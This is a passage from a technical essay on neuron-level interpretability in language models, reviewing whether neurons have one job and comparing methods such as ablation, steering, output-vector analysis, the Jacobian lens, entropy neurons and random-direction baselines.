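The network could use some of its capacity to correct errors, but Linsefors thinks it would probably lose more than it gained. The last reason is that VPD, a method from Goodfire for breaking a model's parameters into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

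The first three reasons make the view plausible without testing it. The count from VPD is more direct, but it would be too low if the method missed rarely needed components. Even if there are fewer components than neurons, they need not correspond to single neurons, as in the example with two features and two neurons.

Another result weakens one argument that neurons have several jobs. A toy model from 2025 appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with just 50 neurons, which would have been a clear case of superposition in a computing layer. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the apparent gain to unintended mixing of the inputs, which had also entered the answers the model was trained to give. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

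If Linsefors is right, a neuron can have one job and still respond weakly to unrelated things. The stream it reads from carries many features, so its input weights will pick up a little of any feature whose direction overlaps with that of the feature it detects. Those weak responses would be noise in its input rather than a second job.

### What the 90% estimate counts

Cammarata's figures for language models come from what the essay calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B. Each neuron counts twice in these figures, once for each pole.

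| Judgement | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

The essay reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. If the same shares held for Qwen3-8B, which has 884,736 poles, a remainder of 3% would still be about 26,500 poles that nobody understands.

When only strong activations are counted, Cammarata's estimate of the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures rises to around 97%, though this is based on fairly small samples. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, for example whether two closely related idioms in different languages are one job or two. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important and kept it in the essay mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

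The wording of the categories matters as much as the thresholds. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" allows several triggers, as long as somebody judges them to be related, so the 90% doesn't mean that nine poles in ten respond to only one thing. It also can't be compared with the 1.7% from 2023 to measure progress, because the 2023 project measured how well a short description predicted a neuron's activations. A neuron could have one main job and still fail that test if the description was bad.

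### Modes

Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. To rely less on that judgment, they grouped a neuron's activations by their role in the network. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons contributed to it and which later neurons it affected, and called this the neuron's subcircuit. They then grouped subcircuits with similar functions into modes.

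In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. When a neuron had several important modes, it had only a few, and the researchers could identify what each did. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This supports Cammarata's general picture, but "most" is a weaker claim than 90%, and a neuron with a dominant mode can still have others. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If the rare mode has little effect on average, the neuron counts as having one dominant mode, but the label "Colorado" would be wrong whenever text about tornadoes activated it.

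Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may also have fewer chances to show a second job because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design. Its MLP layers are divided into many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A neuron processes only the tokens sent to its own expert.

inneratom-ai examined this in two other mixture-of-experts models, where the experts' neurons looked unusually selective. The neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens in place of the router, which suggests that much of the neatness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and notes that its router depends much less on which token it receives. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B avoids the problem, because every token passes through all of that model's neurons.

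### Several descriptions for one neuron

Other researchers have stopped looking for a single label and give each neuron several. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. For each neuron, take 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, spread evenly across that range.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
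3. Show a language model the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster and have it describe what they share.

The researchers set the number of clusters at five in advance, so PRISM can't show how many jobs a neuron has. They instead measure how similar the five descriptions are. Near-identical descriptions suggest one job, and very different ones suggest several.

Each description was tested by having a language model write ten passages that fit it and comparing the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random passages. The score is the probability that a fitting passage activates the neuron more than a random one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

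| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, one description | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of the five descriptions, but that comparison favours PRISM. With only ten passages per description, the best of five useless descriptions would score about 0.61 by chance. The scores in the table are higher, so at least some descriptions capture something real. However, the average description is no better than the earlier method's, and on Llama it is barely better than guessing. Many of the extra "concepts" may therefore be groupings that have little to do with the neuron's activity.

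The way PRISM picks excerpts may increase the number. It ranks them by the neuron's average activation over 512 tokens. An excerpt where the neuron's activation is 10 on one token and zero on the rest averages about 0.02, while one where it stays at 0.1 throughout averages 0.1. PRISM can therefore miss a neuron's strongest activations and select excerpts where it is weakly active throughout.

The *NeuronScope* system lets the number of concepts vary from neuron to neuron. One language model writes a first description of a neuron, keeping every plausible pattern. A second splits the description into separate conditions, and a third groups these by meaning. The system then rewrites each group's description several times to better predict the neuron's activations. In the layers tested, neurons had an average of 2.2 to 2.5 groups in Gemma-2-2B, 2.3 to 2.4 in Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B.

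These averages can't measure the same thing as Cammarata's estimate. If 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-4B had exactly one group, the others would need about 14 each to bring the average up to 2.3. A more likely explanation is that NeuronScope would split "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" into two or three concepts, whereas Cammarata would count one job with offshoots. NeuronScope also fixes the number of groups before it compares any description with the neuron's activations, so better descriptions can't change it. The count therefore partly reflects how finely a language model divides its own first description.

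### New concept or stretched label

Whether a neuron has one job thus depends on when it's fair to group different triggers under one concept. Sometimes that concept is one the person inspecting the neuron hadn't thought of. "V shape" may be such a concept, because it also covers flames and jets of water, which nobody had in mind when they called the unit a cat-and-car neuron. The original description also mentioned cat legs, and a pair of legs can form a V, but so can an open book, a neckline or a road running to the horizon. Finding a V in every trigger is weaker evidence that the unit has one job when so many things can pass for a V.

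The "John" neuron is an easier case. It promotes that name for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer. Its triggers share no topic, but anyone can check that the next word is the same without judging whether two topics are related. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, so looking at outputs may show that many neurons that seem to have several jobs have only one.

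Similarly, some of the "unrelated jobs" of Cammarata's Titanic neuron turned out to be places where the next word was "boat". A tool that used only the earlier words had missed this. Checking the next word was an improvement, but each added kind of connection also makes it easier to find one by chance. Two triggers could be related by topic, sound, spelling, translation or the word that follows. If each of these independently had a 10% chance of linking two random phrases, at least one would link them about 41% of the time.

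The Colorado neuron shows how easily this could happen. "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same three letters, and Colorado is also a state where tornadoes occur. Either fact could satisfy someone who wanted the neuron to have one job, but having two plausible explanations should make a reader more suspicious of both. If the link is spelling, "avocado" and "desperado" should also activate the neuron a little, whereas if the link is weather, "Kansas" and "hailstorm" should.

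Recursive generalization is harder to pin down because it allows chains of connections. In an example that 高 relays from Cammarata, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round shapes and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each link is reasonable, but chains can connect almost anything. If every concept had 20 close neighbours, three steps could reach up to 8,000 concepts, and four steps up to 160,000. Finding a path from rapeseed to broccoli is therefore no evidence that the neuron's responses developed along it.

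Defining a feature more strictly doesn't remove the difficulty. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses a tentative definition from *Toy Models of Superposition*, under which a feature is a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network. This definition replaces the reader's judgement with something measurable. But Cammarata's larger image networks had separate units for particular cars where the smaller ones had a single car unit. By this definition, the single car unit was a mixture of several features, although no ordinary reader would call it polysemantic.

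### How "one job" could turn out to be false

Like any other label, "one job" should be tested on inputs other than those that suggested it. For the V-shape unit, this means predicting which new images will activate it before running them. The most useful images would show the shape without the objects, or the objects without the shape. Examples are a V drawn on blank paper, a bus with a square front, and a cat's face cropped to a circle. If the unit responded to the cropped cat but not to the drawn V, the older description would be more accurate.

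Testing items between the known triggers can also help show whether a neuron has one job or several. A neuron with one broad job should respond to items that fit the description but resemble none of the original examples, while one with two separate jobs should respond to both kinds of example and to little in between.

Recursive generalization also predicts the order in which a neuron's responses develop. Researchers can test this by saving copies of a network throughout its training and examining each one. If the neuron's response to "do it yourself" grew out of its response to "diy", it should respond to "diy" first. If it began responding to both at once, or to the longer phrase first, the explanation would be wrong for that neuron. Cammarata reports watching neurons develop this way and says that the pattern has held everywhere so far. A stronger test would be to record the expected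 order for a random sample of mixed neurons before looking at the earlier copies.

To test the 90% estimate as a whole, researchers need to know how often labellers see one job in a neuron that has several. They could create artificial mixtures by combining the top passages of two unrelated neurons, then hide these among the passages from real neurons. Labellers who called half of the artificial mixtures "one job with offshoots" would presumably mislabel half of the real mixtures too. If they also recognised every genuine one-job neuron, a reported share of 90% would mean a true share of 80%. If they mislabelled 80% of the mixtures instead, the true share would be 50%.

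In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure, with results to follow. Including hidden mixtures of this kind would let the researchers measure how lenient their labellers are, as well as how many neurons they accept.

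## What makes a neuron fire and what it then does

People usually judge that a neuron has one job by looking only at the text that makes it fire. They can be right about this without knowing how the neuron affects the model's output. Whether a neuron "represents" something can depend on both what makes it fire and how it affects the output, because researchers use the word in at least three senses.

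### Three senses of "represents"

Suppose a researcher labels a neuron "French". The label could mean any of the following:

- Correlation: the neuron's activation tends to be higher on French text than on other text.
- Decoding: someone who sees only the activation can tell whether the text is French.
- Use: later layers treat the activation as a sign that the text is French, so changing it makes the model behave as if the language had changed.

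A neuron can correlate with a property and still be of little use for decoding it. Suppose its activation averages 1.2 on French tokens and 1.0 on others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Over a million tokens, the difference between the averages is unmistakable. But if half the tokens are French, guessing from the activation whether a single token is French will be right only about 54% of the time. If the averages were 5 and 1, the guess would be right about 98% of the time.

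Even if a neuron's activation perfectly predicted whether text was in French, that wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron. Its output vector could point in a direction that affects nothing later in the network. More realistically, the model might rely mostly on other neurons that carry the same information.

If the twenty passages that activate a neuron most strongly are all in French, this shows only that its strongest activations occur on French text. To show that its activation correlates with French in general, a researcher has to sample the whole range of activation. To show that French can be decoded from the neuron, they have to test a classifier on new text. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the neuron as a sign of French, and the effect has to be specific to French. If switching the neuron off makes the model worse at German and arithmetic as well as French,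 the model was using it for something, but probably not as a sign of French.

### Information a model holds but doesn't use

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared the information a classifier can find in a model with the information the model uses. Its "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, so the results are only indirect evidence about MLP neurons. The study tested 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute, such as number or tense.

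For each combination, they ranked the coordinates by importance in three ways:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and rank the coordinates by the size of their weights.
2. Train a classifier that assumes each coordinate follows a bell curve, and keep adding whichever coordinate helps it most.
3. Use no classifier. If a coordinate averages 0.9 on singular words and 0.2 on plural words, its score is 0.7, and the highest scores come first.

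Researchers usually judge such a ranking by giving the top coordinates to the classifier that produced it and measuring accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov also tried each classifier with the other rankings, with a random order and with reversed rankings. In almost half the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as it should. In the others, one classifier could do better with a random or reversed order than the other did with its own best ranking. Some of the bell-curve classifier's success came from memorising individual words, which it also did when the researchers gave words random labels. High accuracy can therefore depend more on the classifier than on the coordinates.

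They then changed the values of the top-ranked coordinates and measured how this affected the model's word predictions for the attribute. The third ranking wasn't the best for classification, but it tended to pick coordinates that the model used more. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but isn't the same. A neuron that a classifier singles out, like the sentiment unit or the hallucination neurons, is therefore a candidate for further tests.

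### Switching a neuron off

The simplest of these tests is ablation. A researcher runs the model on some text and records its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token. They run it again with the neuron's activation fixed at zero or at its average, and compare the two losses. Fixing the activation at its average changes the residual stream at each token to

new stream = old stream + (average activation − activation) × output vector

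For example, a neuron might have an output vector of (0.1, 0, −0.2), an average activation of 0.28 and an activation of 5.28 on the current token. Replacing the current activation with the average changes it by −5, so the ablation adds (−0.5, 0, 1) to the residual stream, and all later layers receive the altered stream.

Zero is a poor replacement for a neuron's activation when that activation is nearly always around 3. The later layers have adapted to this steady contribution, so removing it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the activation with its average keeps the steady contribution and removes only the variation.

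Ablation can miss a neuron that the model uses. Suppose three neurons each add 4 to the logit of "Paris", bringing it to 12, and the only serious rival has a logit of 3. Without one of the three, "Paris" still leads by 8 to 3, and its probability drops only from 99.99% to 99.3%. A rarely used neuron is also easy to miss. If removing it raises the loss by 5, but only on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by 0.00005. A researcher would see the effect only by looking at the tokens on which the neuron fires.

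Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance, because any change to the stream may do some damage. Ablating random neurons from the same layer controls for this. In the test of hallucination neurons, ablating random neurons reduced accuracy by more than half as much as ablating the hallucination neurons. Because ablation removes everything a neuron does, damage to one of its functions can also be mistaken for evidence about another. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues (2026) suppressed concepts by changing a neuron's activation only within a certain range of values. This did substantially less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance than masking the whole neuron.

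Weak activations matter little on average, even taken together. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass through the model, the loss rose by 2.9%. This is an average, so it could still include a few serious errors.

### Pushing a neuron

Steering is the opposite experiment, in which a researcher adds the neuron's output vector to the stream whether or not the neuron is active. The *Neuron Persona Library* did this for every neuron in Qwen3-8B:

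1. Measure the typical length of the stream vector after the neuron's layer.
2. Stretch the output vector to 1.25 times that length and add it to the stream.
3. Ask the model "Who are you?" and record the answer.
4. If the answer is incoherent, repeat with smaller pushes, down to half the stream's length.
5. Do the same again, subtracting the vector instead of adding it.

The model normally answers that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba. It took on a non-AI identity in 3.9% of the recorded replies (34,220 of 884,736). For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" with neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up.

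That answer is weak evidence that the neuron represents smallpox. A push longer than the stream vector may be many times larger than anything the neuron produces in normal use. If the stream has length 100, the output vector has length 1 and the neuron's activation never exceeds 10, a push of length 125 is 12.5 times the natural maximum. Later layers then receive an input unlike any from training, and a random vector of the same length might also make the model answer with a strange identity.

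Strong pushes also give unstable results. About a third of the library's replies change when the same prompt runs in a different batch, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared when the library's makers reran them. An AI model sorted the replies, and no human has checked its labels.

Steering also bypasses the part of the neuron that responds to context. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the model itself adds the vector, but only where the text activates the neuron. They chose neurons using the passages that activate each one most strongly, its automatic description and the words it promotes. These neurons steered a model about as well as methods trained for steering. This is better evidence than the smallpox reply, because the researchers had predicted each neuron's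 effect before steering with it.

### Reading the output vector

A researcher can also estimate a neuron's effect without running the model at all. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final stream. Taking the dot product with a neuron's output vector instead shows which tokens the neuron raises and which it lowers. Here is how it works for the output vector (0.1, 0, −0.2) and three made-up tokens, leaving out the rescaling before the unembedding:

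| Token | Its vector | Dot product | Effect at activation 5.28 | Effect at activation −4.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| again | (2, 1, −3) | 0.8 | +4.22 | −3.52 |
| door | (1, 4, 1) | −0.1 | −0.53 | +0.44 |
| blue | (−1, 0, 2) | −0.5 | −2.64 | +2.20 |

The neuron promotes "again" when its activation is positive and "blue" when it is negative. A researcher therefore needs to know the sign of the activation to tell which end of the list of tokens applies.

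The calculation is exact only for the direct path from the neuron to the output. A neuron in layer 5 also affects every later layer, and those indirect effects may be larger. The top words on the list can also mislead, as top passages can, because people find themes easily.

### Describing neurons by their outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs. They took 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 per layer, as well as thousands of learned features from three other models. A language model then described each unit from one of three kinds of evidence:

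- MaxAct: the passages that activate the unit most.
- VocabProj: the 50 tokens at each end of the list just described.
- TokenChange: the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers amplify the unit while the model processes 32 random prompts. This includes the indirect effects that VocabProj ignores.

The researchers tested each description twice. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. A useless description would pass half the time. For the output test, the researchers had the model being studied write short texts while they amplified the unit, then did the same for each of two randomly chosen units. A judge then tried to pick the set of texts that matched the description, and would be right one time in three by guessing.

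Descriptions did best on the test that matched the evidence they were based on, whether inputs or outputs. On the input test, 85.6% of the neurons' MaxAct descriptions passed, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. On the output test, for features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, MaxAct scored 49.2%, VocabProj 56.5% and TokenChange 54.9%. A list of promoted tokens contains no information about inputs, so it is striking that it predicts what activates a neuron this well. Presumably many neurons promote words related to the text that activates them.

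Giving the describer all the evidence at once worked best overall. For Gemma-2, it improved both scores by 6% to 10% over the best single method. The main exception was a version of MaxAct that wrote several descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Its descriptions passed 89.8% of the input tests, slightly more than those based on the combined evidence.

One feature described by Gur-Arieh and colleagues responds to text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Huang and coauthors in which neurons from OpenAI's automated labelling project lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their descriptions.

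### The Jacobian lens

VocabProj and TokenChange both have drawbacks for a neuron in the middle of a network. VocabProj ignores the later layers, and TokenChange depends on a few prompts and an artificially strong push. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer would affect the model's output from then on.

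1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a layer and a token.
2. Calculate how much each coordinate of the final stream, at that token and every later one, would change if each coordinate at the chosen layer changed slightly. The result is a table of rates called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over many tokens and 1,000 prompts, to get one matrix for each layer.
4. Multiply any vector of interest by its layer's matrix, then apply the usual rescaling and unembedding. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

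Averaging across prompts separates a vector's usual effect from its effect in one context. If a small push along the vector raises the logit of "John" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another, but lowers it by 1 in a third, the average effect is +1.

The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its word lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The rates also describe small changes, so they may not hold for a neuron that fires very strongly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. They grouped similar activations, calculated a separate Jacobian for each group and learned how to weight the groups, which mostly meant discarding the bad ones. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic's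 Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, describes the original J-lens as useful but limited, and suggests using it to generate hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

### What neurons add

Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to neurons' output vectors, which let them explain neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron promotes "John" both for the password cracker and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. When its gate is open, the other half of its input is always negative, so its activation is negative and it subtracts its output vector from the stream. Someone who looked only at the tokens that the output vector itself promotes would mistake what the neuron suppresses for what it promotes. Looking only at the neuron's inputs would reveal two unrelated topics but miss the name, as the automatic description did.

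Many neurons that seem polysemantic could be like this one. That would fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Adding two concepts at once would be the more serious kind of mixture, because later layers could not determine from that neuron alone which concept fits the text.

The 99% figure counts occasions, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons add only one concept. A neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when its activation is negative, without ever adding both at once. The figure also depends on the J-lens. If a neuron adds a mixture of two concepts and one has no single-token name, the lens is likely to miss that one, and the neuron will seem to add only the other.

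Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers. Earlier research suggested that representations change as they pass through a model, in which case a researcher would need a new dictionary for each layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is plausible because all layers add to the same stream. If layers 22 and 25 both respond to the same "John" direction, it matters little whether layer 10 or layer 20 added the vector.

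This is compatible with the J-lens having a separate matrix for each layer to account for changing representations, if the middle layers share one format and the last few convert it into predictions. The J-lens results are consistent with that explanation, since the word lists switch from concepts to the predicted next token in the final layers. The explanation is least certain for the early layers, because the lens works badly there.

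### Neurons that promote no word

Entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without favouring any particular word, are hard to interpret with nearly all of these methods. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons adjust confidence.

These neurons sit in the last layer and have unusually large output vectors that barely change the relative scores of different tokens. Training penalises large weights, so the vectors should have shrunk if they were useless. Stolfo and colleagues found that they point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 in its residual stream.

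A vector in one of these directions can still affect the output, because the model rescales the stream just before the unembedding. In simplified form, this step (LayerNorm) divides the vector by its length. Take a final stream of (3, 4, 0), where the first coordinate counts towards "cat", the second towards "dog" and the third towards nothing. Let each logit be 20 times the rescaled coordinate. An entropy neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate:

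| Stream | Length | Logit of "cat" | Logit of "dog" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 12 | 16 | 98% |
| (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 82% |

"Dog" still has the highest probability, but that probability is much lower. This happened because the neuron lengthened the vector, so the rescaling shrank everything else in it.

To confirm the mechanism, the researchers ablated neurons in two ways. One let the rescaling respond to the change, which measures the total effect. The other held the scale at its original value, which measures only the direct effect on the logits. In the example above, the direct effect would be zero. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small part of it. The researchers found entropy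 neurons in five model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

Top examples would reveal little about what an entropy neuron does. Some entropy neurons make the model less confident when it is continuing a repeated sequence, which helps it avoid confident mistakes. A reader might notice the repetition and label the neuron "repeated text", but the passages wouldn't show that it lowers the model's confidence. The list of promoted tokens doesn't help, because the output vector hardly promotes any, and the J-lens wouldn't help either, because no list of words can express "be less sure".

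Ablation shows that these neurons matter, but averaging the changes in loss can hide their effect. Lower confidence increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong, so the changes can cancel out. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by averaging the absolute changes.

They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is overall. When the model is uncertain about the next token, its prediction can shift toward common words such as "the". These neurons also have a clear function that doesn't correspond to a topic.

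### Reading the weights alone

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method of looking for a neuron's concepts in its weights, without running any text through the model. ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A direction that adds 10 to the score of one token in 100 and nothing to the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one that adds 1 to half the tokens and subtracts 1 from the other half has a kurtosis of 1.

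Neurons devoted to one concept tend to have high kurtosis, because they strongly affect a small set of related tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron from a set that other researchers had tied to single concepts had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. ROTATE assumes that a mixed neuron is a blend of several such directions and tries to separate them:

1. Start with one of the neuron's weight vectors and turn it towards directions with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.
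2. Record the result as one "vocabulary channel" and note which tokens dominate it.
3. Exclude those tokens and start again, so that the search finds something new.
4. Repeat 50 times.

Avrahamy and colleagues wrote a description of each channel of 100 random neurons from each of two layers in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, then tested whether text that fitted the description activated the neuron more than other text did. In Llama, 71% of the descriptions passed in one layer and 58% in the other, compared with at most 49% for features from a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma, 46% and 47% passed. A random baseline scored between 17% and 25%.

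They also removed single channels from a neuron's weights, which is a finer test than switching off the whole neuron. This suppressed the neuron's response to some inputs and left its response to others intact. They then merged the channel descriptions into one description per neuron. In direct comparisons, these merged descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on text that activates the neuron. However, ROTATE searches only for directions that favour particular tokens, so it has no obvious way to describe an entropy neuron.

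### Patterns in the text or in the model

Some interpretability researchers have a more basic objection to studying activations, whether of neurons or of learned features. Activations come from running text through a network, so they reflect the structure of the text as well as that of the network, and may contain patterns that the network never uses. Suppose that all the Russian text in a corpus happens to be about chess. If the model uses a neuron only as a sign of Russian, the passages that activate it most will still all be about chess. Its activations on that corpus can't show which of the two the model uses it to detect.

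Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Those explanations can't describe anything learned, since the networks were never trained. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For a neuron's label, one alternative is that neurons in an untrained network would get similar labels on the same text.

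The second part of the objection is that a network may compute something that no neuron shows. Three ReLU neurons can compute the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

output = ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(x − 2)

| x | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

A careful reader would label the neurons "x above 0", "x above 1" and "x above 2". These labels are correct, but they don't show that the neurons together compute a square. The rest of the network uses one particular weighted sum of the activations, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the many other sums one could take. With three neurons, a reader can identify the sum from the output weights. In a layer with thousands of neurons and many overlapping calculations, that might not be possible.

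People who study neurons can reply that they no longer look at activations in isolation. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones respond to it, and Shone and Dunlap examine what each neuron adds and test it by intervening. In the squaring example, tracing the third neuron's output would lead to the same place in the network as tracing the other two, which would suggest studying the three together. A critic can answer that these researchers have conceded the point, since their explanation depends on information about the rest of the network, and the right unit turned out to be a sum of three neurons.

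How much this matters depends on how complicated the sums are. If three neurons with clear labels combine to produce a square, starting from the neurons does little harm, because the labels remain true and help explain the result. If a typical calculation needs its own weighted sum of a thousand neurons, the labels will help little. The squaring example can't show which case is more common in language models.

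Studying weights without activations isn't enough either, because weights acquire meaning only through something outside the network. Someone who knew every weight of a classifier would know exactly how it separates group A from group B, but couldn't say whether the classifier was safe without knowing what A and B are. ROTATE gets part of the meaning of weights from the vocabulary, but Avrahamy and colleagues still described its channels using the passages that activated them most, from a sample of two million tokens.

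## Neurons compared with other directions in the network

In the squaring example, the network used a weighted sum of three neurons, and no single neuron showed what the network was computing. A layer's neurons can be combined into infinitely many such sums, each corresponding to a direction. Anyone who inspects individual neurons therefore needs a reason to expect them to be more informative than other directions, and the usual reason is based on the network's architecture.

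### What the nonlinearity does to a rotation

Suppose a layer of two ReLU neurons receives the sums (3, −1). ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The second neuron's output is now −1 instead of 0.

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what the network computes if the matrices that write to it and read from it are rotated to match. This doesn't work for the neurons in an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity sits between the layer's two matrices. Mixing neurons before the nonlinearity changes the computation, though renumbering them doesn't, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output vector.

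This proves that the neurons' axes differ from other directions, but not that they are interpretable. A network has the same axes before training, when its weights are random. Training could exploit these axes, because a neuron can cut off small or negative values only along its own direction. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) mentions this nonlinearity as an explanation that researchers offer anecdotally. Experiments are needed to determine whether training places features along the axes.

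Researchers also have reasons to prefer other directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that researchers can often find a combination of neurons that tracks a single feature, even when the individual neurons seem to respond to a mix of features. Neuroscientists have found similar "population codes" in the brain, especially in the motor cortex. But the paper also notes that scaling up the activations in one layer can switch neurons in later layers on or off, so going twice as far along a direction needn't give twice as much of the same feature. The same problem applies to individual neurons, since each neuron is a direction.

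### The random-direction baseline

A researcher can test whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions by inspecting both in the same way. For each random direction, the researcher chooses random weights, computes the weighted sum of the layer's activations for every input, and lists the inputs with the highest sums. If readers find as many patterns in these lists as in the lists for neurons, neurons have no advantage on this test.

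In 2013, Christian Szegedy and coauthors compared single units with random directions, which are random combinations of units, in a network that classifies handwritten digits. One unit responded most to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and another to digits with a diagonal straight stroke. The random directions looked just as meaningful. One responded most to digits with a loop at the lower left, and another to digits with a round stroke at the top. The researchers concluded that there was no distinction between single units and random directions.

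Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used pictures labelled with a total of 1,197 concepts. People had marked things such as objects, parts and materials, and a computer had labelled the colours. Their method scores a unit as follows:

1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures.
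2. Mark every position above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept by the area that is either.
4. If the best score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

This threshold is lenient. If a concept covers 0.5% of the total area, a unit can pass when only 7.7% of its marked area shows the concept, compared with 0.5% by chance. Zhou and colleagues report that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

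Researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it. When the researchers retrained the later layers on the rotated units, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for retraining on the original units.

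### How both results can hold

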